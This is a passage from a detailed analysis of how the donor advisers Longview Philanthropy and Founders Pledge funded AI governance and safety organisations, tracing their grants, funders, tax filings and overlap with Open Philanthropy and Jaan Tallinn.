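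In August the organisers had named two AI groups, CHAI and GovAI, that would probably receive money if the fund paid out that day. GovAI is much more clearly an AI governance group, but it received nothing in December, and Giving What We Can did not explain why. So no grant that Longview is publicly known to have recommended before 2023 was made specifically for AI governance. The money for CHAI was not due to go out until January 2023.

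Longview may have done more in the field than its published grants show. Its main business was advising a few very rich people in private, and Giving What We Can warns donors that many of its recommendations are not public. Longview may have sent large sums to governance groups based on its own research, or it may have sent very little or mostly passed on what Open Philanthropy's staff thought. The published grants are not enough to tell which, and they are an unrepresentative sample because Longview picked them partly for being easy to explain.

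### What Giving What We Can's evaluation found

Giving What We Can evaluated the fund in 2023 to decide whether to keep recommending it. Six of the 16 fundraising organisations it surveyed said they might rely on Longview as an evaluator if it were reviewed favourably. Because a gift to the fund often frees up money for Longview's other grants, Townsend also looked at Longview's grantmaking beyond the fund.

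He saw nearly all the reasoning behind several of the fund's grants, but only Longview's messages to donors about the others. He also had partial or full access to the files on six other grants or investigations, the internal process document, and an annotated list of advisers. The researchers could spend about ten working days on each organisation they evaluated, and they spent much of that time on planning and correspondence.

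Townsend was impressed. Longview had a larger network than he had expected and had helped to start or shape some of the projects it funded. For one of the fund's grants, another funder had referred the project to Longview, whose staff then consulted two well-qualified independent advisers, questioned the earlier funder and collected references on the people involved. They made later payments depend on the first year's results. Townsend looked for gaps in the reasoning and found no important ones, but the subject was technical and he had to trust Longview and its advisers on most of the key premises.

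That grant is a fair example of how an adviser can be useful when it did not discover the project. Longview checked another funder's judgement with people who could have disagreed.

Longview's written report to donors is supposed to include numerical predictions, but Townsend found that forecasts were optional in practice, and Longview told him that it checked them only when deciding whether to renew a grant. In at least one case it had hardly discussed how large the grant should be. The amount of reasoning varied a great deal, though larger grants mostly got more, which seems sensible. Longview also had no fixed measure of benefit and no set standard for grants to meet. It ranked the current options informally and funded those at the top. Townsend accepted its explanation that it made too few grants to justify a more formal system.

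He saw many indirect signs that Longview coordinated with other funders, such as references to agreed shares and exchanges of internal reasoning, but did not check any example in detail. He saw only one of the proposals that Longview had turned down after serious work.

The evaluator was also far from independent. Giving What We Can had conceived the fund and run its communications, and it gave up that role only partway through the evaluation. Giving What We Can and Longview were then both projects of the same legal entity, Effective Ventures. Townsend had announced the fund and answered donors' questions about it. He disclosed the organisational conflicts and warned that neither he nor his colleague had deep expertise in catastrophic risks. He also thanked Tom Barnes of Founders Pledge, among others, for comments on the draft, so Founders Pledge had helped to review the assessment of Longview.

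Giving What We Can recommended the fund and assigned it half the budget of its own fund for catastrophic risks. The other half went to the Long-Term Future Fund, because Giving What We Can could find no good reason to prefer either. I give the criticisms more weight than the praise because they ran against Townsend's interest and he could support them from Longview's own files.

### The growth of AI grantmaking after 2022

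The fund's second round, in August 2023, included its first published grant for AI governance. Longview recommended $220,000 for ARC Evals (now METR), which tests whether new AI systems could do catastrophic things. The idea was to test large systems before release and, if one proved dangerous, to require strong guarantees that it would not act that way. Giving What We Can's *Longtermism Fund* (2023) reports that the group could use more money, on the order of millions of dollars over 18 months. Another $110,000 went to Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas at Harvard, who study how AI models work internally. AI grants made up about 59% of the $562,000 round, up from 40% in the first.

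In 2024 most of the fund's money for AI went to European groups advising on the EU's AI Act. Longview Philanthropy's *2024 Report* also lists $150,000 each for the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technical experts in government, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, one of the four organisations Founders Pledge recommended that year.

Longview then opened its private advice to more people. In April 2025, it invited anyone planning to give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety to see its best current grant recommendations (Longview Philanthropy, Sim and colleagues, 2025, *Longview is now offering AI grant recommendations to donors giving >$100k*). After an introductory call, staff would match donors with grants that suited their interests, location or industry. Longview planned to focus on projects that the largest donors were unlikely to fund in full, and it argued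 that donations to these projects could do several times as much good as money from existing donors. It had already held group sessions for finance professionals and for employees of a technology company.

Such donors could also join the Frontier AI Fund, a private discretionary fund. Between December 2024 and September 2025 it raised $20 million and paid out $11.1 million to 18 organisations, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund*. The average of about $617,000 was nearly nine times what CHAI had received in 2022. The recipients worked on research, engineering, advocacy and training people for the field. Longview has not published how much each one received. It sends reports to donors and offers the first report to people considering a gift of more than $100,000.

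Longview Philanthropy said in November 2025 that it had directed over $50 million to more than 50 projects that year. The figure covers all its causes and combines its private funds, its public fund and its individual advice, so it isn't a total for AI or for AI governance. In 2022 Sempere had been unable to find a fund manager with much background in AI, but by November 2025 Longview had six AI grantmakers. Longview Philanthropy's *About* now lists ten people on the AI team, including specialists in American AI policy, the role of middle-sized powers, and ways to verify how others use computing power.

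The public fund, renamed the Emerging Challenges Fund, took in $1.5 million from 2,171 donors in 2025, about 3% of what Longview directed. Longview is now closing the fund and will put gifts that arrived by 30 September 2026 into a last round of grants. Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund* gives the fund's lifetime total as more than $3.5 million. Longview plans to publish a final grant report later this year. The private funds will continue, and Longview has said that not publishing their reports online lets it support riskier or confidential work.

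## Whose money the advisers moved, and who paid their costs

Longview names almost none of its private donors, and Founders Pledge publishes totals for all causes together, so outsiders can't tell exactly how much either adviser directed to AI governance before 2023. Some of the donors, and the funders who paid the advisers' staff, are easier to identify. Open Philanthropy paid part of Founders Pledge's costs in the same years that Founders Pledge relied on Open Philanthropy's research, so the funding might have influenced Founders Pledge's advice.

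### From a pledge to a gift

A founder who joins Founders Pledge gives nothing on the day she signs. If she owns 20% of a company that investors value at $50 million, her stake is worth $10 million on paper and a 2% pledge is worth $200,000. If the company later sells for $5 million, she owes only $20,000, and if it fails she owes nothing.

If a founder makes money from a sale, she can pay the pledged share into a donor-advised fund at Founders Pledge, according to its *Trustees' Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2024). An adviser talks to her about her values and suggests organisations that the researchers rate highly. Once she has chosen one, staff check it, and the trustees or their delegates approve the grant. The money may stay in the fund for years before a grant is approved.

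According to Founders Pledge's *2022 Impact Report*, 80 new members pledged $1.3 billion that year, and the whole community granted $67 million to charities and funds. The pledges and grants probably came from mostly different people, because most of the $1.3 billion depended on companies that the new members had yet to sell, while the $67 million came from people who already had cash. The ratio of grants to pledges therefore doesn't show how many founders keep their promises.

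Of the $67 million, $26 million went to organisations that Founders Pledge rated as high-impact opportunities. Members sent the other $41 million elsewhere, and much of it probably went to causes chosen by the donors themselves. Most of the $26 million came through personal advice to 136 members, who followed 60% of the recommendations and gave more than $21 million as a result. Founders Pledge itself attributed those gifts to its advice, and didn't explain how it treated members who would have supported the same charity anyway.

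Founders Pledge counted $66 million for its recommended organisations since 2015, so only about $40 million had gone to them in the seven years before 2022. The $66 million was less than a quarter of the $284 million that members had granted to charities of all kinds. Founders Pledge also reported $839 million "donated to the charitable sector" since 2015. It did not explain the gap between the $839 million and the $284 million, which is probably largely money still in donor-advised funds and gifts that members made through other channels.

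Founders Pledge did not say how much of this went to AI governance, or to existential risk as a whole. In 2022 members made 616 grants across 37 causes. The three recommended organisations Founders Pledge featured were a climate group, a vitamin A programme and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, which studies frontier military technologies and opened that year with seed money from Founders Pledge. The lab's work overlaps with AI governance, but the report doesn't give the size of the grant. The $66 million covers all recommended causes over eight years, so the amount for AI governance must be far below it. Erik Bergman's gift, from which conference guests sent $61,190 to CHAI and CSET together, is one of the few with exact sums.

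Later accounts also show that more than $143 million went to recommended organisations in 2024, over $85 million of it through a programme for ultra-rich partners, who help to develop research questions in the areas that interest them. A few such donors can provide much of an adviser's total, and can change both the total and the mix of causes from one year to the next.

### Longview's private donors

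Longview's best-documented early client is Ben Delo, the BitMEX co-founder whose planned partnership with Open Philanthropy fell through. Karnofsky confirmed that Effective Giving UK, as Longview was originally called, looked for and assessed giving opportunities for Delo "and others", whom he didn't name. Delo gave the same account in an email quoted in Gunther (2019), *Meet Ben Delo, the billionaire philanthropist*, writing that he had worked with Effective Giving for over a year. That was in June 2019, so he must have become a client by the middle of 2018, the year Natalie Cargill founded the organisation.

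Karnofsky described Effective Giving as Delo's first point of contact with effective altruists. According to Gunther, however, Delo had already met the philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of the movement, through a childhood friend, and MacAskill introduced him to Effective Giving. If Gunther is right, Effective Giving deserves less credit for bringing in a new donor, because MacAskill could have sent Delo straight to Open Philanthropy. But MacAskill could hardly have found the time to do what Effective Giving did over the next year, when it helped Delo settle on a cause and look for grants.

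In spring 2019, Delo signed the Giving Pledge, a public promise by billionaires to give away most of their wealth. May (2019) reported in *Britain's youngest self-made billionaire joins the Giving Pledge* that by then he had supported CHAI and a joint project on pandemics by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He had provided seed money for the Forethought Foundation, which MacAskill had founded. Gunther also listed Delo's support for a study of how people understand the effects of nuclear weapons and his agreement to fund the careers adviser 80,000 Hours.

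Neither reporter gave the size of these gifts or said who had recommended them. The only recorded sum is £5 million for teaching fellowships at Worcester College, Oxford, where Delo had studied, which was unrelated to the long-term future. CHAI is the only AI organisation that he clearly funded, and it was already an Open Philanthropy grantee. When Karnofsky announced that Delo would provide $5 million a year, he gave CHAI as an example of what such money supported.

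Delo's prosecution ended that plan, but President Trump pardoned him and his two co-founders in March 2025, according to Kris Yotam's wiki's *Ben Delo*.

Longview Philanthropy says that three donors it connected with the Giving Pledge went on to sign it, but doesn't name them. Delo is presumably one, since he signed while he was a client. Longview's advisory board now includes Taryn Jensen, who manages relationships at the Giving Pledge, Louis Salkind, president of the Bright Horizon Foundation, and the investor Luke Ding. Being on the board doesn't prove that Salkind or Ding ever gave money on Longview's advice. The two advisers' networks did overlap, since Ding was also a trustee of Founders Pledge in 2024 and one of the major donors it thanked in 2022.

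### The FTX Future Fund's $15 million

Longview's largest known source of grant money before 2023 was an institution, the FTX Future Fund, which was part of Sam Bankman-Fried's philanthropy and opened to the public in late February 2022. In its June update on the EA Forum, the fund reported 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. Longview received $15 million, about 11% of that total and the largest award that the fund's staff had picked themselves.

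Longview was to regrant the money. The Future Fund had already given budgets to more than 100 individuals, called regrantors, who could propose grants for its staff to screen. It hoped they would know of projects its own team had missed. The grant to Longview tried the same idea with an organisation, and the staff called it the most distinctive grant they had picked.

The stated purpose of the Future Fund's $15 million to Longview was Longview's own grantmaking in global priorities research (the study of how to do the most good with limited resources), nuclear weapons policy and other longtermist issues. Those other issues could have included AI governance. But in the Future Fund's breakdown by subject, the $15 million is the only entry under "Other", and its staff-picked awards include only one under AI, for $5 million. So the Future Fund probably did not have AI in mind, although Longview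 might have spent some of the money on it.

The amount Longview was paid is harder to establish. According to a July 2022 entry on the EA Forum, Longview "has received" $15 million, but the only source for this is the Future Fund's own list of grants, which covered awards that could go unpaid for months. Neither the June announcement nor the press reports after the collapse show how much had reached Longview.

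The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November 2022 and wrote that they were devastated that many committed grants were now in doubt (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. The team also had "fundamental questions" about the legitimacy of the business that had funded the grants (Fortune, 2022). Some university researchers never received the money they had been promised, and others tried to return theirs before anyone could order them to (American Bankruptcy Institute, 2023, summarizing a Reuters report). Our World in Data, a research publisher, avoided these problems because its trustees had made their own checks and turned down an offer.

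Longview's nuclear programme shows the effect most clearly. In March 2022 a staff member, Kit (2022), advertised in *New Nuclear Security Grantmaking Programme at Longview Philanthropy* for someone to help lead it, and expected initial grants of up to $10 million. Longview had already committed $1.6 million to the Council on Strategic Risks. In December, Kit added a note that the total was still to be determined "as we seek new funders for this work". The note doesn't mention FTX, but the timing leaves little doubt that the two were connected. Longview would hardly have needed new funders within a month if it had held the full $15 million and felt free to spend it. Either much of the money never arrived, or Longview was holding some back in case it had to return it.

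The collapse therefore removed the largest known sum that Longview could have spent at its own discretion. The Future Fund was also less of an outsider than the source of its money suggests, because its chief executive, Nick Beckstead, had previously worked at Open Philanthropy, where he investigated a large grant to Founders Pledge.

### Who paid the advisers' own costs

That grant was one of six that Open Philanthropy lists for Founders Pledge. The four from before 2023 add up to $8,755,600. The first carries the date September 2016 in Good Ventures' *Grants Database*. Open Philanthropy's main payments to the two advisers were:

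| Date of award | Adviser | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | Founders Pledge | $1,032,947 | European expansion and a developer, over two years |
| February 2018 | Founders Pledge | $5,222,653 | General support, over three years |
| December 2020 | Founders Pledge | $1,500,000 | General support |
| November 2021 | Founders Pledge | $1,000,000 | General support |
| April 2022 | Longview | $500,000 | Nuclear security grantmaking, over two years |
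| February 2023 | Founders Pledge | $2,250,000 | General support, over two years |
| December 2023 | Longview | $4,020,258 | Operating costs |
| October 2024 | Longview | $15,961,273 | Operating costs |

Founders Pledge could spend general support on anything within its mission, including salaries, events or the software behind its donor-advised funds. In 2022 it spent 34% of its budget on research, advice and education across every cause from climate change to animal welfare, so only a small part of Open Philanthropy's money can have paid for work on AI.

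Open Philanthropy's *Founders Pledge — General Support (2018)* gives the fullest reasons for any of these grants. Founders Pledge had won more pledges since 2016, and a large percentage of its members' donations had gone to organisations that took an evidence-based approach. Its expansion in Europe had gone less well than planned, and it had turned to the United States and Canada. Open Philanthropy hoped that three years of funding would let the staff spend less time fundraising for Founders Pledge itself. The $5.2 million consisted of three grants, and Open Philanthropy revised the sum in September 2019, so some of the money may have been granted after 2018.

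Open Philanthropy made the $1.5 million grant of December 2020 as part of its work to grow the effective altruism community, according to its *Founders Pledge — General Support (2020)* (2020). It gave another $1 million in November 2021, according to its *Founders Pledge — General Support (2023)* (2023). None of this money came from the AI team's budget.

Other donors also funded Founders Pledge's own work. Its 2022 list of major donors includes Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, Erik Bergman, and some anonymous donors. Members supplied more than 53% of its fundraising income in 2024. At the end of that year it held $18 million in unrestricted cash, enough for 19 months, which implies running costs of about $11 million a year. Open Philanthropy's 2023 grant, spread over its two years, would have covered roughly a tenth of that. Open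 Philanthropy probably covered a much larger share in 2018, when Founders Pledge was smaller and the grant averaged about $1.7 million a year.

Longview's case was very different before 2023. The $500,000 was for the grantmaking of one person, the nuclear specialist Carl Robichaud, according to Open Philanthropy's *Longview Philanthropy — Nuclear Security Grantmaking* (2022). Open Philanthropy also lists several small project grants, none for general costs, such as $60,000 for an event on far-UVC light, a way of disinfecting air. Some of these may also date from 2022. Longview charged its clients nothing, so other donors must have paid most of its staff for five years. Longview doesn't name them in its descriptions of its staff, board and policies.

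Open Philanthropy began paying Longview's operating costs in December 2023. Open Philanthropy's *Longview Philanthropy — General Support* (2023) reports a total of $4 million from four grants. At one point Open Philanthropy reported only £900,000 (about $1.14 million) for the same purpose, so the other grants were probably added later. It then made a much larger award, listed as $15,162,840 in *Longview Philanthropy — General Support (October 2024)* (2024) and as almost $16 million in Open Philanthropy's current list. The only listed grant to Longview from Open Philanthropy's AI budget was $770,076 for policy work at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Its place in the list suggests that it dates from 2023.

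### Whether the payments gave Open Philanthropy influence

Open Philanthropy had the opportunity to influence Founders Pledge. It renewed its support four times, and each time its staff could consider whether they liked the results. In 2018 they counted members' donations to evidence-based organisations in Founders Pledge's favour. Anyone at Founders Pledge who read that would have learned that Open Philanthropy cared where members' money went. But the standard was broad, and a malaria charity would meet it more easily than a think tank working on AI.

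Founders Pledge may also have relied on Open Philanthropy's AI research simply because it relied on specialists in many fields. In 2022 it named GiveWell, Charity Entrepreneurship and the Happier Lives Institute as research partners alongside Open Philanthropy, and said these partners let it find recommendations more quickly. Its small team would probably have deferred to Open Philanthropy on AI even without a grant.

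The timing of Founders Pledge's later AI recommendations fits this explanation. In 2024, Open Philanthropy's two-year grant was still running, but it did not prevent Founders Pledge from recommending four AI organisations on the basis of its own evaluations. By then, however, Founders Pledge depended less on Open Philanthropy. An anonymous donor supporting its climate fund let it keep 4.8% of an eight-figure gift for operating expenses. That came to about $2 million, nearly as much as Open Philanthropy had given for two years. Having several such backers makes it easier for an adviser to disagree with any one of them.

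Open Philanthropy may have had more influence through its choice of which advisers to support. It funded two organisations that already shared much of its outlook, so it had no need to tell them what to recommend. An adviser that thought concern about advanced AI was mistaken would probably have needed other funding. This would produce agreement even if all the advice was honest, and disclosure does little to prevent it.

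Founders Pledge and Open Philanthropy both disclosed the grants. Founders Pledge described them as "unrelated" to its report on existential risk, which is fair, since the money was not for AI research. Open Philanthropy published the sums and noted that Founders Pledge's staff had reviewed the 2018 and 2020 announcements before publication. That is a reasonable courtesy to a grantee, but it means those announcements are not independent appraisals.

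Longview goes further and has a written policy, the closest thing to a reply from either adviser. It bans money from frontier AI companies, their founders and board members, the foundations those people control, and any other company or industry body with a direct commercial interest in Longview's areas of work. Donors have no more say over Longview's choice of focus areas than over its evaluations. Founders Pledge described no comparable rule in its 2022 report. Under a rule like Longview's, it might have had to think hard about a gift from a former head of Google.

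The policy covers donors who try to dictate an evaluation, but not a funder that pays salaries and can decide not to renew, a position Open Philanthropy has held since December 2023. Open Philanthropy's money is unlikely to explain Longview's support for CHAI in December 2022, because Longview's only sizeable grant from it by then appears to have been for nuclear work. Longview's staff consulted Open Philanthropy anyway. Longview doesn't say when it adopted the policy, so it may not have applied before 2023. Nor does Longview say what share of its costs Open Philanthropy now covers.

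## Which AI governance organisations received the money, and whether Open Philanthropy funded them too

Public records link the two advisers to only six organisations that worked on AI before 2023. Open Philanthropy funded at least four of them before the advisers did. The clearest exception is a laboratory in Berkeley that Founders Pledge helped to start.

The table separates governance work from technical safety research, which tries to make AI systems behave as intended, and recommended grants from donor-directed ones. The sums include only gifts of known size, so the real amounts may be much larger.

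| Organisation | Work | Adviser and date | Known sum | Status | Open Philanthropy's support | Who came first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | Governance | Founders Pledge, by December 2020 | $17,910 | Recommended | $101.9 million by August 2021 | Open Philanthropy |
| CHAI | Mainly technical | Founders Pledge, by June 2019 | $43,280 | Recommended | $17.1 million by June 2022 | Open Philanthropy |
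| CHAI | Mainly technical | Longview, December 2022 | $70,000 | Chosen for its public fund | As above | Open Philanthropy |
| GovAI | Governance | Longview, August 2022 | None | Named as a likely grantee | Nearly $3 million by July 2022 | Open Philanthropy |
| Stanford Existential Risks Initiative | Training in both | Founders Pledge, 2021 | Unknown | Recommended | Endorsed it, according to Founders Pledge | Unclear |
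| Berkeley Risk and Security Lab | Governance of military technology, including AI | Founders Pledge, 2022 | $1.86 million | Recommended | None known at the launch | Founders Pledge |
| Alignment Research Center | Technical | Founders Pledge's US charity, 2022 | $2,179,000 | Almost certainly donor-directed | $1.5 million during 2022 | Open Philanthropy |

The table omits the advisers' grantees in biosecurity, nuclear policy and forecasting. It also omits a gift Ben Delo made to CHAI while he was Longview's client, because neither the amount nor the person who suggested the gift is known.

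This account surely omits other gifts. Founders Pledge's *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community* lists CHAI without an amount or date, and Founders Pledge says there that the list is incomplete and respects donors' confidentiality. Longview does not publish most of its private recommendations. Siviq, a website that republishes tax data, lists grants of $219,000 to Rethink Priorities and $116,285 to the Horizon Institute, but the first was for AI governance in Europe and resembles the grants that Longview made in 2024.

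Even so, the Berkeley lab accounts for about 93% of the known money in the recommended rows. CHAI received 86% of the remaining $131,190. The only known sum for an organisation devoted mainly to AI governance is the $17,910 that conference guests sent to CSET.

Hannah Yang, who handles communications for Founders Pledge's researchers, put the seed grant that launched the lab at $1.86 million. The lab's best-known work on AI came later. According to Founders Pledge's *Reducing global risks*, the lab identified blind spots in policy on the most advanced AI models, and in early 2024 presented the first public evidence of how leading Chinese AI laboratories evade American export controls on chips. Only part of the lab's work is AI governance. If its own money opened the lab, Founders Pledge can't have copied an earlier funder's choice.

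### Open Philanthropy and the founding of CSET

Anyone who recommended CSET did so after Open Philanthropy, which in January 2019 recommended $55 million over five years to Georgetown University to create it. In *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, Open Philanthropy reasoned that if AI kept advancing quickly, people would ask governments to act more often, and the results would depend on how well officials understood the technology. It worried that national security officials cared too much about staying ahead of rival countries, because a lead does nothing to prevent accidents, and pursuing one might start an arms race or tempt a state to strike first.

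Open Philanthropy called its grant to CSET the best chance it could expect for some time to fill one of the most important gaps it knew of. But it worried that useful advice might be impossible so early, and that CSET might prompt regulation before anyone knew what to regulate. It would also have to reconsider its support if Jason Matheny left. The two organisations were close from the start, since CSET's director of strategy, Helen Toner, had been a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy.

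Open Philanthropy added $8 million to its original grant in January 2021 and another $38.92 million over three years that August, bringing the total to $101.92 million. It committed about $5,700 for every dollar that the conference guests gave to CSET. Other members of Founders Pledge may have given privately, but they would have had to give a great deal for their contributions to be significant next to Open Philanthropy's.

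Founders Pledge was unsure how much of CSET's funding gap others would fill. Open Philanthropy awarded CSET the $8 million one month after Founders Pledge updated its report on existential risk.

### CHAI, GovAI and two other funders

CSET is an extreme case because one funder created it. CHAI and GovAI had more supporters to choose from, and two smaller channels give some idea of how much Open Philanthropy dominated their funding.

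The Survival and Flourishing Fund began in 2019 with about $2 million that came originally from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. It calls itself a "virtual fund" because it organises applications and evaluations to help donors decide where to give. It is therefore a kind of donor adviser, although Tallinn was the only donor in both of its 2022 rounds. Another funder is EA Funds, which includes the Long-Term Future Fund.

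According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021), each of six recommenders estimates how much good an extra dollar would do for each applicant at different grant sizes. For example, a recommender might think that a think tank's first $200,000 would be very valuable but that anything above $600,000 would achieve little. The recommenders discuss and revise their estimates. Each donor then decides how far to defer to each recommender, software calculates the grants, and the donors can adjust the result. The system favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about, so a grant does not need general agreement.

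According to the EA Forum, Open Philanthropy had given CHAI over $17.1 million by June 2022. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had given nearly $780,000 by then, and EA Funds a little over $120,000. Open Philanthropy provided 95% of the combined total of about $18 million.

GovAI was smaller and its funding slightly more mixed. The EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI* lists nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy by July 2022, over $600,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and over $170,000 from EA Funds. Open Philanthropy provided roughly 80% of the total of about $3.77 million.

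The funders' own lists support the GovAI figures. Open Philanthropy lists $450,000 for general support in 2020 and $2,537,600 for building the field, a total of $2,987,600. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $591,000 from Tallinn in the second half of 2021. Longterm Wiki's *General Support of Centre for the Governance of AI* adds $17,000 from the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb in the first half of that year, bringing the fund's total to $608,000.

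Both percentages leave out a lot of funding. GovAI was part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute until June 2021, and grants to the institute could pay for GovAI's staff without appearing under GovAI's name. GovAI also had other early funders, so a full count would include more money from both Open Philanthropy and others.

CHAI's total has a similar problem. In the second half of 2021, Tallinn was to give $248,000 and McCaleb $250,000 to a collaboration between CHAI and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that helps university research groups. If the EA Forum total leaves out those grants, adding them lowers Open Philanthropy's share of CHAI's money from 95% to about 92%.

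The percentages also leave out gifts that donors made on the advisers' recommendation. If private donors had given CHAI another $1 million, Open Philanthropy would still have supplied 90% of the total. The same amount given to GovAI would reduce Open Philanthropy's share from 80% to about 63%. Longview, which named GovAI as a likely grantee in August 2022, advised people who could give that much, but no public record shows that any of them gave GovAI $1 million.

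A more basic weakness is that the comparison covers only three funders, all with roots in the same small community, and leaves out universities, governments and ordinary foundations. The 80% is a share of what those three gave, so GovAI may have depended on Open Philanthropy for less than that.

The two smaller channels also overlapped. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues reported in *July 2021* that EA Funds' Long-Term Future Fund had received $675,000 from Tallinn through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Recommenders in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's second round of 2021 recommended another $1,417,000 for it. So some of the money that looks like EA Funds' contribution was Tallinn's. Oliver Habryka judged applications in both places, as a recommender in that round and a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund.

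Tallinn also funded the advisers. Founders Pledge listed him among its major donors in 2022, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022) include $200,000 from him for Longview.

### The AI grants in Founders Pledge's tax filings

Founders Pledge Inc., the organisation's American charity, has to list its grants in its yearly tax filing, and several websites republish the lists. Kindora's *Founders Pledge* highlights three grants to AI organisations:

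- $2.179 million to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to align AI with human interests;
- $1.096 million to the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco;
- $1 million to the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab at Carnegie Mellon University.

Only the ARC grant on this list dates from before 2023, and Founders Pledge's researchers almost certainly did not choose it. The list therefore doesn't show that Founders Pledge was a major funder of AI safety before 2023, or that it had broken away from Open Philanthropy.

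GrantExec and Kindora label the filings a year late. The "2024" list in GrantExec's *Founders Pledge Inc* shows total assets of $7.66 million, which ProPublica's *Founders Pledge Inc* gives as the figure for the end of 2023. Intellispect's *Founders Pledge Inc* also dates the same 76 grants, worth $33,029,496, to the year ending in December 2023. Kindora's "2025" list likewise covers 2024.

With the labels corrected, the Carnegie Mellon grant belongs in the 2023 list. The Center for AI Safety received $909,000 in 2023 and $1,096,000 in 2024. ARC received $1,846,000 in 2023 for the team that later became METR, and $147,000 in 2024. The $2,179,000 is in neither year's list, so Founders Pledge must have paid it earlier.

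The Survival and Flourishing Fund's list for the second half of 2022 includes a $2,179,000 grant from Tallinn to ARC for general support, matching the amount and purpose in Founders Pledge's filing. Two funders are unlikely to have chosen that figure independently, so Tallinn must have accepted the recommendation and passed the money through Founders Pledge late in 2022. The payment was nearly 9% of the $25.1 million that Founders Pledge Inc. granted that year, but it came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's process.

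Open Philanthropy had also supported ARC, with $265,000 and then $1.25 million. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center — General Support (November 2022)* dates the first grant to March 2022 and the second, which covered two years, to November. Tallinn's single gift was therefore larger than Open Philanthropy's total commitment to ARC by the end of 2022, but neither Founders Pledge nor Longview had persuaded him to make it.

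The later grants follow the same pattern. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 round, Tallinn's new money included $1,096,000 for the Center for AI Safety, $584,000 for the training programme MATS, $184,000 for METR and $147,000 for ARC. Founders Pledge Inc. reported the same four sums for 2024. The evidence for 2023 is weaker. The grants to the Center for AI Safety and Carnegie Mellon are probably Tallinn's too, because they appear in a list with several projects he had backed through the fund in 2022, including a small group trying to prove that some forms of AI alignment are impossible.

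Open Philanthropy funded the Center for AI Safety too. Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc* lists two grants dated 2023, totalling $9.2 million, from Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for the grants Open Philanthropy recommends.

Founders Pledge did nothing improper in processing these payments. A donor may find it convenient to give everything through one charity. The tax filings don't show which grants Founders Pledge's researchers recommended, and ProPublica notes a donor-advised fund only in the filing for 2024. Any total of Founders Pledge's AI grants calculated from these lists will therefore consist mostly of Tallinn's grants.

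### Whether the overlap continued after 2022

Founders Pledge's June 2024 recommendations are a useful test because its own researchers had evaluated the organisations. Barnes named FAR AI, the Effective Institutions Project, the Institute for Law and AI, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience.

Open Philanthropy's support is clearest for FAR AI. Granted AI, a website for grant-seekers, names Open Philanthropy as the funder of a FAR AI programme that makes grants to safety researchers. Most of the documented early support for the other three came from Tallinn and EA Funds, though Open Philanthropy may also have funded some or all of them.

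Tallinn was to give the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, previously called Alpenglow, $885,000 in the second half of 2021 and, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2022), $908,000 in the first half of 2022. The Institute for Law and AI grew out of the Legal Priorities Project, which received $135,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund in 2021, as EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) reports. Late in 2022, the project was also recommended for $115,000 from Tallinn, and FAR AI for $524,000 in the same round. Tallinn gave the Effective Institutions Project $210,000 in 2024.

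So another evaluator had assessed at least three of the four well before Founders Pledge recommended them. Founders Pledge now relied less on Open Philanthropy's opinion, but it was still choosing among organisations that people in its network knew. Its charity also handled some of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money for them. Founders Pledge is listed in the fund's 2024 round as the receiving charity for $1,083,000 from Tallinn to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, so it is hard to tell from totals alone how much Founders Pledge's recommendation raised.

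Later in 2024, according to its *Rapid Response Fund*, Founders Pledge recommended the Center for Responsible Innovation and a project at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) on detecting and responding to threats from advanced AI. Before launching CSET, Open Philanthropy had paid for outreach about *Technology Roulette*, a CNAS report, and it used the report's argument about technological superiority to justify the CSET grant.

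Global Shield is the best candidate for an organisation that Founders Pledge supported early. It lobbies governments to prepare for all kinds of global catastrophe, including those that AI might cause. Six Founders Pledge members and the Founders Pledge Global Catastrophic Risks Fund together gave it $550,000. In September 2024 it hosted a summit in the United States on how to carry out a federal law on catastrophic risk, and members of Congress and emergency officials attended.

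The two accounts of who first funded Global Shield differ slightly. Giving What We Can's *Founders Pledge* calls the grant "seed funding to launch the organization". Founders Pledge wrote that it had responded to an urgent funding gap, which allowed the team to continue its work and launch. Since the team was already working, it had probably received money from someone else, but Founders Pledge does not name an earlier donor or mention Open Philanthropy.

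Tallinn also funded Global Shield. His 2024 grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund included $404,000 of new money for it and $43,000 for another group hosted by the same charity, Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs. Founders Pledge Inc. reported one grant of $447,000 to that charity in 2024, exactly the sum of the two. It isn't clear whether the $550,000 includes any of this money. Even if it does, Founders Pledge's members and fund helped a new organisation get started when its money was running out. In Founders Pledge's earlier record on AI, only its support for the Berkeley lab was of this kind.

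### Why shared grantees are weak evidence of copying

Much of the overlap with Open Philanthropy's grants would have happened without any copying, because there were few organisations to choose from. In 2021 Adam Gleave, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, wrote in EA Funds' grant report that CHAI was the only academic lab with a critical mass of people working on technical AI safety. That made it the obvious choice for anyone making a large donation to that kind of work at a university, or advising someone who was.

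Suppose, for example, that ten organisations in a field deserve support and Open Philanthropy funds eight of them. An adviser who picked two of the ten at random would choose two Open Philanthropy grantees 62% of the time (8/10 × 7/9), while an adviser who copied Open Philanthropy would always do so. Someone who initially put the chance of copying at 50% should raise it only to about 62% after seeing two shared grantees.

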